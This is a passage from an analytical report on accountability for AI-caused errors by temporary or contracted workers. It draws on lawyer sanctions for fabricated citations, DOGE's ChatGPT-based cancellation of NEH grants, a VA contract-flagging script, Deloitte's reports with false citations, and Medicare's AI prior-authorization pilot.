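Rule 11 allows a judge to sanction any lawyer who "is responsible for the violation", so Martinez might have been able to act against the freelancer directly. He had good reason not to, because he heard only from Millan and the government's lawyer, and the freelancer's side reached him only through Millan, who had an interest in blaming her. Signers' accounts are not always reliable; Vaquill's guide describes a Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern for cases he himself had found with ChatGPT. A disciplinary board can ask the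 freelancer for her own account, but it would also lack the destroyed documents.

The orders in Dehghani's case show that Millan had to report the freelancer, but they do not show what New York did about it. The state keeps complaints against lawyers confidential unless a court imposes public discipline, so a dismissal or a private warning would not be made public. In the Arizona case, the judge did not order anyone to report the contractor. LAWCLERK's only part in the sanctions was to receive a copy of the order.

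Some firms respond to a false citation by dismissing whoever drafted it, much as hospitals end a locum's placement. Dismissing the drafter does not warn the next firm. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) criticised a senior lawyer who had fired a new lawyer for using AI. The senior lawyer had not explained why she failed to read the cases herself, or why she did not treat the mistake as a lesson.

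Better records would make drafters easier to hold to account. The judge in Webb's case has a standing order requiring lawyers who use AI to keep enough records, such as their prompts, to show that they used it properly. A lawyer in that court could not safely hire a freelancer who destroys all records of the work on delivery. Bam told the Arizona court that her firm would now require research logs from its brief writers.

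### Why the rule suits temporary work, and where it fails

Lawyers remain answerable for filings they signed, even after they leave the case or the job. Webb's client had replaced his firm before the first hearing on the false citation, but the judge still fined him eight months later. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court publicly reprimanded Rudy Renfer, a federal prosecutor who had filed a brief with fabricated quotations from an AI tool and had since left the post. The court said it would ordinarily have gone beyond a reprimand, but he had already suffered professional consequences.

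The rule is also fair to most signers. Bam and Millan could read the brief, look up every case in it, and refuse to sign, so neither was a moral crumple zone. Murphy was closer to being one because he had no part in writing the briefs, but he had agreed to serve as local counsel and could have asked to read them.

The client may still lose more than anyone. Mavy had 45 days to find another lawyer or continue without one, and the plaintiffs in Oregon lost their claims altogether. Millan's fine went to the court, not to Dehghani. A client who wants compensation normally has to sue for malpractice and prove that the lawyer's mistake caused a loss.

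Courts can also enforce a signing rule only after somebody notices the error. The government's lawyers caught the errors in Dehghani's case, but in Mavy's they raised none of the false citations and the judge found them. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a worse failure in a California dispute over custody of a dog. One side's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer did not notice and copied them into a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. The appeal court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on the fake cases, but ruled against the man who appealed because his own lawyer had drafted the order.

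Courts increasingly criticise lawyers who fail to check their opponents' citations, and some have refused to award them their fees. A member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own documents are accurate is a "slippery slope". But in litigation an opponent has a reason to check the work, a safeguard that most medical letters and government reports lack.

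### Do sanctions reduce false citations?

Nobody appears to have measured whether fines and reprimands deter lawyers, but several judges doubt that modest fines work. The Arizona judge agreed with a colleague in Alabama that if fines and reprimands deterred lawyers, there would be fewer cases to cite. In March 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each, explaining that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees* (2026).

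The best-known count comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. Vaquill's guide reports that the database listed 239 American cases involving lawyers in February 2026, and 1,492 American cases of all kinds by October. The figures are not comparable because the second includes people who represented themselves. Both include cases where the court only gave a warning.

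Even a consistent count of cases could not show whether sanctions work. Cases could multiply while sanctions worked, because more lawyers used AI and more opponents checked citations. The count also misses most false citations if The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucination Stemming from Contract Lawyer's Research* is right that many never appear in a court decision and that most state trial decisions are missing from the main legal databases. A better test would check every citation in random samples of briefs filed before and after a court announced heavier penalties. It would also need separate results for briefs written by outside contractors, who may never hear of a sanction that names only the signer.

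## Who answered when short-term government appointees used AI?

In the better documented of two American cases from 2025, the government answered in court for two short-term appointees' use of ChatGPT, and the court did not penalize the appointees. In the other, an appointee explained the errors in his code to reporters who had obtained it.

All three people worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created by executive order in January 2025 and which Elon Musk ran at first. Part of DOGE was a temporary organisation with an 18-month agenda, and DOGE staff worked inside other agencies, which had not chosen them. An order in February gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants in consultation with DOGE staff. That deadline explains some of the hurry in both cases.

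### Ending 1,400 grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, has funded books, archives, museums and research since 1965. Expert panels, agency staff and an advisory council normally review an application before the chair decides. The agency very rarely terminated a grant. One official who had worked there for about two decades could recall only a couple of cases, and those he described involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

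In early April 2025, more than 1,400 grantees received notices ending grants worth over $100 million in total. On 7 May 2026, Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled the terminations unlawful in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She reconstructed the events from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

DOGE had recruited Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, both in their twenties, and another agency had hired them as political appointees. Neither had worked in government, run a grant programme or judged humanities projects. When they first met the agency's leaders on 12 March, its staff were already rating recent grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox had also started his own list by searching grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality"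 and filing the results under headings such as "Craziest Grants".

Fox then looked for more grants to end among those that staff had not linked to DEI. He worked as follows:

1. He took the short description of each grant from the agency's spreadsheet. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.
2. He gave each description to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and explain itself in under 120 characters.
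3. He copied the answers into his own spreadsheets as "DEI rationales".
4. He merged them with the staff ratings into lists of grants to cancel, which he sent to the agency's acting chairman.

Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The phrase "relate at all" was so broad that many unlikely projects qualified. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and a plan to digitise old broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra. It also answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but no for one in which veterans in West Texas would discuss war literature.

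McMahon suggested that the repeated requests might have led ChatGPT to infer that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and to supply them. That is a guess, and the vague question alone could explain the results.

ChatGPT probably influenced the reasons recorded for ending grants more than the number of grants that ended. The two men put about 1,477 grants on their cancellation lists and spared only about 40 awarded under President Biden. Of the grants that ended, 1,057 were labeled as DEI. The other 400 or so had no such label and ended mainly because the previous administration had awarded them.

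### The name on the letters

The acting chairman, Michael McDonald, held the legal authority over the agency's grants. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had produced the rationales, and he later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to end. On 31 March, Fox told him that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. On 1 April, McDonald objected in an email to Fox that a grant should continue if the rationale itself showed no DEI component. But he added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice.

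Fox sent the termination notices from an email address outside the agency. McDonald had allowed DOGE to use his name, and DOGE staff typed it at the bottom. The notices referred to the president's agenda and did not mention ChatGPT.

McDonald testified that he had been the "final decider", but he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. The judge had to establish who had actually made the decision, and she called his name on the notices "simply a fig leaf". If she had treated it as a lawyer's signature on a brief, McDonald would have been the person to answer for the notices. He resembles the operator in a moral crumple zone, since grantees would naturally have blamed him for choices he did not control, although he could have refused to let his name be used.

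### How the use of ChatGPT came out

Grantees and scholarly associations sued in May 2025. The government gave the court 27 documents as the full record of the decision. None mentioned AI or showed who had chosen the grants. On that evidence, Judge McMahon held in July 2025 that the plaintiffs would probably win their free speech claim, but had not shown they were likely to win their claim that DOGE had exceeded its powers.

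In December she ordered the government to disclose the rest. It produced about 3,700 more documents, which were the first to show that ChatGPT had been used. The claim about DOGE's powers, which had looked weak in July, succeeded in May.

The evidence was unusually good because Fox had worked through the grants in bulk, and the spreadsheets preserved ChatGPT's answers row by row. In the Victorian child protection case, the department could not check the prompts because they were in the worker's own account.

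Other records did disappear, because McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had used Signal, a messaging app, with automatic deletion. The plaintiffs asked for sanctions over the lost messages, but McMahon refused. The plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the case. In a case without such complete spreadsheets, the loss could have mattered much more.

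### Three reasons the terminations were unlawful

The terminations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The government may choose what it says and which projects to support in future, within the limits Congress sets. But the endowment's grants pay for other people's speech, and the government may not take back a grant because it dislikes the viewpoint. McMahon found that DOGE had done this to projects it associated with DEI, and that it had also penalised grantees for a perceived association with President Biden's administration.

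The terminations also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. When the government classifies by race, it must show a compelling reason and a closely tailored method. In hundreds of cases, the only reason in ChatGPT's output was that a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected trait. The government cited merit and reduced waste, but nobody at DOGE had compared the projects' merit. Congress had also told the endowment to support work on the country's diverse cultures, so some of the subjects held against projects were reasons to fund them.

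Finally, DOGE had no statutory authority to end the grants. Congress had given power over them to the chair, and an executive order cannot transfer that power. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory", which made it hard to defend Fox and Cavanaugh for overruling the chair.

The government argued, among other things, that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the labels. Judge McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question, set the test and adopted the answers. The judge compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for invented cases in a brief. Fox described the answers as an intermediate step, but the government could not name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale.

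Under this reasoning, AI output becomes the government's own when officials adopt it as part of an official decision, even if they do not understand the tool. Fox's uncertainty about what "DEI" meant in ChatGPT's answers was therefore no excuse. He had done nothing to prevent the model from discriminating, and no one had to show that he intended it to.

The ruling is a limited precedent on AI. It comes from a trial court, so other judges need not follow it. Fox had also searched for words such as "gay" and "tribal" himself, and he defended many of ChatGPT's labels under oath. He agreed, for example, that a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI because it focused on "a singular race". An appeal court could therefore find discrimination without deciding who is responsible for a chatbot's answers. The ruling on authority does not depend on AI, because DOGE would have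 lacked the power to end the grants even if Fox had read every application. If McDonald had run the same prompt and made the decisions himself, that would have removed the objection to DOGE's authority but not the constitutional violations.

### What happened to the two appointees

The plaintiffs sued Fox and Cavanaugh in their official capacities. Such a suit is legally a claim against the office, so the judgment binds the government, and a successor can replace a defendant who leaves. McDonald, for example, was a defendant when the case began, but by the time of the ruling Adam Wolfson had become acting chairman and replaced him in the suit.

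Official-capacity suits are useful against temporary staff because an appointee's departure does not end the case. But the appointee does not pay in such a suit. The court awarded no damages, and its orders to withdraw the notices and stop enforcing them apply to the government.

To make the two men pay damages, someone would have had to sue them personally, which American law almost rules out here. No general statute lets people claim damages from federal officials for violating the Constitution. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims in a few situations, but in 2022 it refused to allow one for retaliation against speech.

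Professional regulation and employer discipline were no more promising as routes to accountability. The two men's work required no professional licence that a regulator could take away. Their employer, DOGE, was unlikely to discipline them for cuts it was celebrating. It announced the cancellations on social media and claimed savings of $163 million. McMahon recorded no disciplinary finding against either man, nor anything like the findings Australia published against departed officials.

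The appointees did have to explain themselves under oath, and in public. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the plaintiffs posted videos of the testimony on YouTube in March 2026. The judge first told them to take the videos down, but allowed the videos back later that month. She reasoned that officials have less claim to privacy over their official conduct, and that the government had not shown a specific and serious injury. The American Historical Association, one of the plaintiffs, also described the testimony in *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026). Such publicity may harm a career, but it is not a sanction, and its effects are hard to predict.

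### The money and the appeals

The government must withdraw the termination notices and may not reassign the money because of them, but McMahon did not order it to pay anyone. Claims for money owed under a government contract generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, and the government argued that the whole dispute belonged there. McMahon disagreed because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and did not ask her to order payment. If the endowment still does not pay, the plaintiffs may need to bring a second case in the Court of Federal Claims, which cannot hear a claim while an overlapping one is pending in another court.

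A ruling in a different dispute points to the same difficulty. In August 2026 a federal appeals court blocked a mass freeze on Biden-era grants but said that agencies could not be forced to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

The government had 60 days to appeal against the May 2026 ruling, and it is unclear whether it did. An obvious ground would be that the case belonged in a different court. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court sided at least partly with the government on which court should hear challenges to grant terminations. McMahon found that her case differed from both, but a higher court might disagree and overturn her decision without addressing the use of ChatGPT. One of the associations, the American Council of Learned Societies, had appealed in August 2025 after losing some of its wider claims about the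 dismantling of the agency. The appeals court declined to speed up that appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

Even full payment would come late for some grantees. One scholar lost a fellowship that depended on the endowment's money. Another said the agency had required her to take a year's leave from her university for a $60,000 book project, then ended the grant before it began.

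### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

The Department of Veterans Affairs runs about 170 hospitals for veterans and relies heavily on outside contractors. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who had founded a small e-commerce company, joined DOGE's work there on 17 March 2025 with no experience of government or health care. He used AI to help write the code for a tool to find "MUNCHABLE" contracts, his label for those the department could do without, and finished the first version on his second day. He left DOGE after less than two months.

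In June 2025 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, published an examination of the tool. It had obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts from a source and shown them to about half a dozen experts in AI and government purchasing. All of them said the code was flawed.

The tool used a general-purpose language model, first to extract details such as each contract's number and value, and then to classify the contract as "munchable" or not, based mainly on whether it directly supported patient care. Both steps used only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. Newer models could have processed more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the department already had under contract.

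The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. In a separate analysis of the prompts, ProPublica found several kinds of error:

- **Wrong values.** The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, which would come to more than $37 billion. Some were worth as little as $35,000. Accurate figures were available in a public database.
- **Missing information.** In one case the model found none of the details it was looking for, assumed that the contract was for administrative support, and flagged it. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely.
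- **Undefined terms.** The prompt did not explain which consultants were "necessary" or what counted as DEI. The model flagged internet services for the department's offices because they were several steps removed from patient care.
- **Unrealistic alternatives.** The model flagged more than 500 contracts because the department's own staff could supposedly do the work. The department had a hiring freeze and was planning to cut about 80,000 jobs.

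The instructions were also biased towards cancellation. ProPublica found that the clarifications Lavingia had added in response to earlier mistakes dealt only with contracts the model had failed to flag. He thought he had probably added one of them after a colleague complained that the tool was not aggressive enough.

Lavingia accepted that the tool had made mistakes. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He blamed a lack of time and suitable tools. He also said that department staff had corrected the wrong values and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review.

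The department defended the exercise as a "commonsense precedent". Its spokesman said it was reviewing all 76,000 of its contracts, and that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each one several times before any cancellation. The department said it would not end a service to veterans, or any service it could not provide itself, without a contingency plan.

If that account is accurate, Lavingia's list was only a starting point. But employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, some had only hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel, and one email limited the justification to 255 characters. That is a reason to ask how thorough the later reviews were, though it does not show how staff handled Lavingia's list.

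### Did the flags cause cancellations?

The department said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, but members of Congress had tried and failed to get the details. ProPublica identified at least two dozen cancelled contracts that were on Lavingia's list. They included maintenance of a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research, analysis of blood samples for a research project, and tools for measuring and improving nursing care.

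Little can be concluded from those matches. If the department had picked 600 of its 76,000 contracts at random, about 16 would have been on a list of 2,000, which is not much lower than two dozen. But reporters could count only the cancellations they identified, so the true overlap may be far larger. The department may also have cancelled some contracts before the tool existed. Nobody outside the department can tell how much the flags influenced the cancellations without a full list of them, with dates and reasons.

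In the humanities case, McMahon looked for examples of an official who had disagreed with the AI's answer and acted on the disagreement, and found none. The same test would be useful here, and the veterans department could support its defence by publishing the flags its staff had rejected. The department had cancelled fewer than 600 contracts in total when the article appeared, so at least 1,400 of the flagged contracts had survived. That suggests more restraint than DOGE showed at the endowment, but staff may not yet have reviewed some of those contracts.

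### A court record and a leaked script

| | Humanities endowment | Department of Veterans Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI read | A short description of each grant | About the first 2,500 words of each contract |
| What followed | More than 1,400 grants ended | Over 2,000 contracts flagged, at least two dozen of them cancelled |
| Evidence of human review | The acting chairman objected and the appointees overruled him | The department described several reviews but did not release the details |
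| How the details emerged | Court-ordered disclosure and sworn testimony | A source gave reporters the code and the list; the appointee gave interviews |
| Who was held responsible | The government, by a federal court | Nobody, as far as the reporting shows |

Much of the difference in outcome comes from the kind of harm. The humanities grantees could argue that the government had punished speech and discriminated by race, which gave them a constitutional claim and the right to demand evidence. A company that loses a contract to maintain ceiling lifts has no obvious claim of that sort. The government can usually end a federal contract for its own convenience, so the company may gain little by proving that a model misread the first few pages of the contract. Patients who depend on the lifts are not parties to the contract.

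Reporters could not compel the department to answer or to reinstate a contract, and they depended on Lavingia's willingness to talk. He had posted a version of the code online in late March, with Musk's approval, and later went through it in detail with ProPublica. By then DOGE had dismissed him. He confirmed that the dismissal followed an interview he gave *Fast Company* magazine about his work, and the department declined to comment. If the interview was the reason, he lost his post for talking about the work rather than for its errors, which would discourage other appointees from being as open.

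The humanities grantees waited 13 months for their ruling, but ProPublica published its findings less than three months after Lavingia wrote the tool, while the department was still reviewing its contracts and could correct mistakes.

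## Who answers when a government hires a firm that uses AI?

The DOGE appointees were known by name, but when a government hires a firm, the public may never learn who used the AI tool. The firm answers for the work, mainly to the department that pays it. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte had to correct two government reports containing false citations, and it gave back part of its fee for one. No employee publicly answered for either report. Firms that use AI to help decide individual cases can face much closer supervision, as they do in a new American Medicare programme, but the affected patients are not parties to the contract.

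Contracts matter so much here because management consultants do not need a licence. Some Deloitte partners are chartered accountants, whose professional body can discipline them, but nobody needs that qualification to review a welfare system or plan a health workforce.

### The Australian welfare report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* says the system automatically penalises jobseekers. Deloitte was to check the system's code against the law and the department's own policy. It delivered its final report in July 2025.

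On 22 August a journalist told the department (DEWR) that a welfare academic had found errors in the report. Emails and letters that DEWR later released show that the report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. The report also attributed an article to Carolyn Adams that did not seem to exist, and gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney.

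Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which Australia's Department of Finance has also released. DEWR had approved a tool based on ChatGPT for analysing the system's code. Shortly before delivering the report, however, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI platform to shorten a summary of a court case about Robodebt and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, they gave the software the source list and the draft citations, and told it to complete the citations in the required style. Language models often fill gaps with something plausible, which probably explains why some of the false titles resembled real ones.

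Deloitte had taken the usual precautions. It said everyone on the team had been trained to check AI output against the sources, and that staff had reviewed this output and corrected some errors but missed others.

DEWR and Deloitte disagreed about what the firm had disclosed. Deloitte told the finance department that DEWR had been "advised of the nature and cause of the errors". DEWR replied that Deloitte's staff had apologised immediately but had never said that AI was the cause. It asked Deloitte to correct its statement and return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. DEWR argued that the instalment was payable for a report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

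Deloitte gave a partial refund. The sum DEWR requested was roughly 22% of the contract's total value of about A$440,000. Deloitte also sent corrected documents in late September, after a review directed by its chief risk officer, and insisted that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. Its covering letter listed a new passage disclosing the approved code-analysis tool, but none disclosing the tools that had caused the errors.

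Before releasing the letters, officials blacked out the names of the Deloitte staff involved. This is normal privacy practice, but a later client could not tell from the letters whether the same people were working on its own report.

### The Canadian health workforce report

The second report was longer and more expensive. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a 526-page plan for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which was short of nurses and doctors. The province paid just under C$1.6 million for the plan, in eight instalments, and published it in May 2025. That November the *Independent*, a local news outlet, found that it cited papers that did not exist, some attributed to real researchers who had never worked together. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing academic, said one paper listed under her name "does not exist" and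 that she had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors.

Deloitte Canada said that it had not used AI to write the report but had "selectively" used it to support a small number of citations. It promised corrections and said they would not affect the findings. That is hard to accept without an outside check, because the *Independent* found that the report had drawn on invented papers for conclusions about cost-effectiveness. Those conclusions may still be right, but somebody has to find real evidence for them.

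When Paoli wrote in late November, nobody had announced a refund, and the provincial government had not publicly addressed the errors. The premier had taken office only the month before, and a government of a different party had published the report.

In both cases, outsiders caught errors that the firm and the government had missed. Invented citations are among the easier AI errors to catch, because a person named as an author can recognise that the paper doesn't exist. If an AI tool had misread a line of the welfare system's code, a jobseeker who lost a payment as a result would have had little chance of tracing the error to a consultant's report.

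### Medicare's AI reviewers

Some contracted firms affect individuals much more directly. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It hired one technology firm for each state to review requests for certain treatments using AI and human clinicians, including requests for knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Traditional Medicare had seldom required approval in advance.

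CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out two routes for a doctor or hospital:

1. **Ask first.** The firm should normally decide within three days, or two if delay could endanger the patient. If it refuses and the treatment goes ahead anyway, Medicare denies the claim.
2. **Treat first.** Medicare holds the claim while the firm requests the medical records and decides whether the treatment met the coverage rules.

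Software alone can approve a request, but a licensed clinician must review every refusal. Firms can also dismiss a request without considering medical need if, for example, the patient's Medicare number is missing, but they earn nothing for doing so.

The firms earn money only when Medicare does not pay. Suppose Medicare typically spends $10,000 on a treatment in one area and rejected 10% of claims for it as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS deducts that 10%, because Medicare was already saving that money, and the firm can receive 25% of the remaining $9,000, or $2,250 per refusal. CMS then adjusts the fee using a quality score that reflects the firm's accuracy and speed. According to the EFF, a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, a low score reduces the fee by only 5–10%. A firm with a poor score would still receive at least $2,025.

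Other rules reduce the incentive to refuse everything. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a firm loses its fee if the doctor resubmits successfully or wins a later appeal. A wrongful refusal is therefore profitable mainly when the doctor and patient give up. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like and can ask to discuss the case with one of the firm's clinicians, all at the firm's expense. CMS also audits decisions and can demand a correction plan, withhold payment or remove a firm from the pilot.

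Giving up may be common because a formal appeal is hard to reach. A patient whose request is refused in advance can use Medicare's appeals process only after receiving the treatment and having Medicare deny the claim. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the doctor must also warn the patient in writing before the treatment that Medicare may not cover it. A patient who cannot risk the bill has to rely on the doctor to resubmit the request.

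The reviewing clinician holds a licence, so a state board could in principle discipline them for a reckless refusal. But the patient may not know whom to complain about, because CMS doesn't require the refusal letter to name the clinician, though it does require a detailed explanation.

### The first year's results

The pilot started badly. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six firms between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. Arizona's firm had sent no decision letters. Washington's firm, Virtix, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of refusals. In Ohio, Innovaccer missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. The New Jersey firm took full responsibility for its backlog, and the Arizona firm blamed technical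 problems and a late start.

EFF's records show that one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two firms refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. Innovaccer warned CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Innovaccer earned nothing from those approvals, so a financial incentive to refuse requests did not cause its early failure.

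The number of refusals does not show how many were wrong. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that firms in Texas approved about 62% of requests at first submission and 84% after further review. If both figures cover the same requests, more than half of the initial refusals were later reversed. Many doctors may have left out a document the first time, or the firm may have refused too readily. The remaining 16% could include both unnecessary treatments and valid requests that doctors abandoned. An independent check of a random sample of refusals would help distinguish between these explanations, particularly if it included cases that nobody resubmitted.

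CMS defends the pilot by arguing that some doctors bill Medicare for expensive procedures that do not help patients and may injure them. It says that the coverage rules have not changed and that doctors who get approval first will know they will be paid. Firms can also exempt doctors from review if their requests are reliably approved. CMS set the threshold at 90% of requests approved but allowed firms to lower it, and Virtix Health announced a threshold of 80% in its *WISeR Model* (2026). A firm cannot earn fees on an exempt doctor's requests, so the lower threshold is some evidence that refusing requests is not Virtix's only aim.

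Critics object to the delays and to how the firms are paid. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals that Hanson cites, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients called the pilot "horrendous". The American Medical Association warned CMS that paying firms according to the services they deny creates a clear risk that they will deny necessary care. EFF adds that an AI recommendation may sway the clinician who sees it, so human review may be a weaker safeguard than it seems.

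The evidence for delay is strong because CMS's own letters document it. There is much less evidence on whether the firms' refusals were medically wrong, and Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

GAO, Congress's watchdog, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the technology firms. It also found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. The regional contractors that process Medicare claims must now follow the firms' decisions. These contractors are also private companies, but Medicare pays them for the cost of their reviews.

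In July, the Senate defeated an attempt to end the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot a month earlier, but that bill stalled. Congress could try again when the current temporary spending law expires on 11 December 2026.

### What a contract can require

The Australian review and the Medicare pilot show how differently a government can use a contract to control AI.

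| Contract term | Australian welfare review | Medicare pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | Department approved AI for code analysis; firm also used it for citations | Use of AI is the point of the contract, but little is public about the systems |
| Human review | Firm's staff checked the output and missed errors | Licensed clinician reviews every refusal |
| Audit | Firm checked its own report after the complaint | CMS audits decisions regularly |
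| Records | Firm could describe the tools and instructions it had used | Firms must keep and share documents that support a decision |
| Repayment | Department asked for the final instalment back | Firm loses its fee if a refusal is overturned |
| Exclusion | Finance department considered whether the errors were a "Significant Event" | CMS can remove a firm for poor performance |

Disclosure works best if it continues throughout the contract. British procurement guidance issued in February 2025, PPN 017, includes sample questions for departments to ask bidders about whether they will use AI to deliver a service. In the United States, the White House budget office told agencies in an April 2025 memorandum to consider requiring disclosure when a contractor might use unrequested AI. A question at the bidding stage would probably not have caught the Australian problem, because Deloitte's staff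 used AI on the citations at the very end. A contract could instead require the firm to get approval for each new use of AI and to submit a list of all uses with the final report.

Audit and record-keeping terms let the buyer check what the firm says. The Medicare firms must help with appeals by "retaining and sharing all relevant documentation to support the determination". It would be safer for the terms to state that this includes the software's recommendation. Otherwise, an appeal might show what the clinician decided but not what the AI suggested. Buyers also need to verify the records they receive. In August, an American appeals board concluded that a contractor may have used AI to falsify financial documents in a payment dispute (Robles, 2026, *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*).

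Repayment is simplest when the buyer still holds some of the money or has tied a payment to quality. A long-standing American clause for fixed-price services lets the government require the contractor to redo faulty work for free. If redoing the work would not fix the problem, the government may "reduce the contract price to reflect the reduced value of the services performed". It is hard to work out how much false footnotes reduce a report's value, but DEWR avoided the problem by asking for one whole instalment back.

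The buyer could in theory recover more than the fee under an indemnity, but it has to show a loss, and a false footnote may cause a department little harm beyond embarrassment. The firm's liability may also be capped. Deloitte's letters to DEWR carry a notice that its liability is limited by a scheme under Australian professional standards law.

A large consultancy probably worries more about losing future work than about refunding A$97,587. In the UK, the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, lets public bodies exclude a supplier whose breach of an earlier public contract was "sufficiently serious". That includes a breach that ended in termination, damages or a settlement, so a firm may prefer to offer a voluntary refund to avoid one of those outcomes. In Australia, Deloitte told the finance department that its errors could not have "a material adverse impact" on the matters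 listed in its contract. The buyer should make that judgment itself, because the firm has an interest in the answer.

### Who can enforce the contract

Jobseekers have no contract with Deloitte, and Medicare patients have none with the firms that review their treatment. If a patient in Ohio waits six weeks in pain for an approval, CMS can penalise the firm, but the patient receives none of the money. A successful appeal gets the treatment paid for but does not compensate the patient for the wait. For that, the patient would have to sue the firm outside the contract, as the Abu Ghraib detainees did with CACI, and persuade a court that the firm owed them a duty of care. NHS patients in England have a much easier claim because the hospital's duty to them is non-delegable.

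The buyer can enforce the contract but may have reasons not to do so publicly. DEWR wrote that the false citations created a reputational risk for itself as well as for Deloitte. It had commissioned the review to reassure people about a system that could cut off their income, and it would have lost that reassurance if it had found the whole report unreliable. Region, an Australian news site, reports that the corrected version appeared on the Friday before a long weekend in much of the country. An accompanying statement from the department's head focused on the welfare system. DEWR did press Deloitte for money and for a statement about the corrections that it could publish, so it was not simply protecting the firm, but it started doing so only after the journalist's call.

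CMS has a similar conflict of interest, because it needs the same firms to make its pilot succeed. It did send them warning letters within weeks of the launch, but the public didn't see the letters until late October, after EFF had sued to get them.

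## How could responsibility be assigned when the user soon leaves?

A worker who will be gone in a week usually has less to fear from an AI error than a permanent colleague who makes the same one. A bigger penalty does little if nobody can trace the worker or the worker cannot pay. It generally works better to make the host organisation liable and have it keep records that still show who did what after the worker has left. Parts of this arrangement exist in medicine, law and finance, but no host appears to have combined them for temporary staff who use AI.

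### A simple model of the incentive to check

Imagine a worker who cares only about avoiding punishment. For that worker, checking a piece of AI output pays if the check costs less than the penalty they can expect for skipping it:

**cost of a check < e × d × a × r × S**

- *e* is the chance that the output contains an error which checking would catch.
- *d* is the chance that somebody later discovers the error.
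- *a* is the chance that they attribute it to this worker.
- *r* is the chance that the worker is still within reach of someone who can impose a sanction.
- *S* is what the sanction would cost the worker.

The table uses invented figures. One output in a hundred contains a catchable error, the sanction costs £10,000, and a check costs £10 (five minutes at £120 an hour).

| | Permanent worker | Temporary worker |
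|---|---|---|
| Discovery (*d*) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Attribution (*a*) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Reach (*r*) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected penalty for not checking | £36 | £6 |

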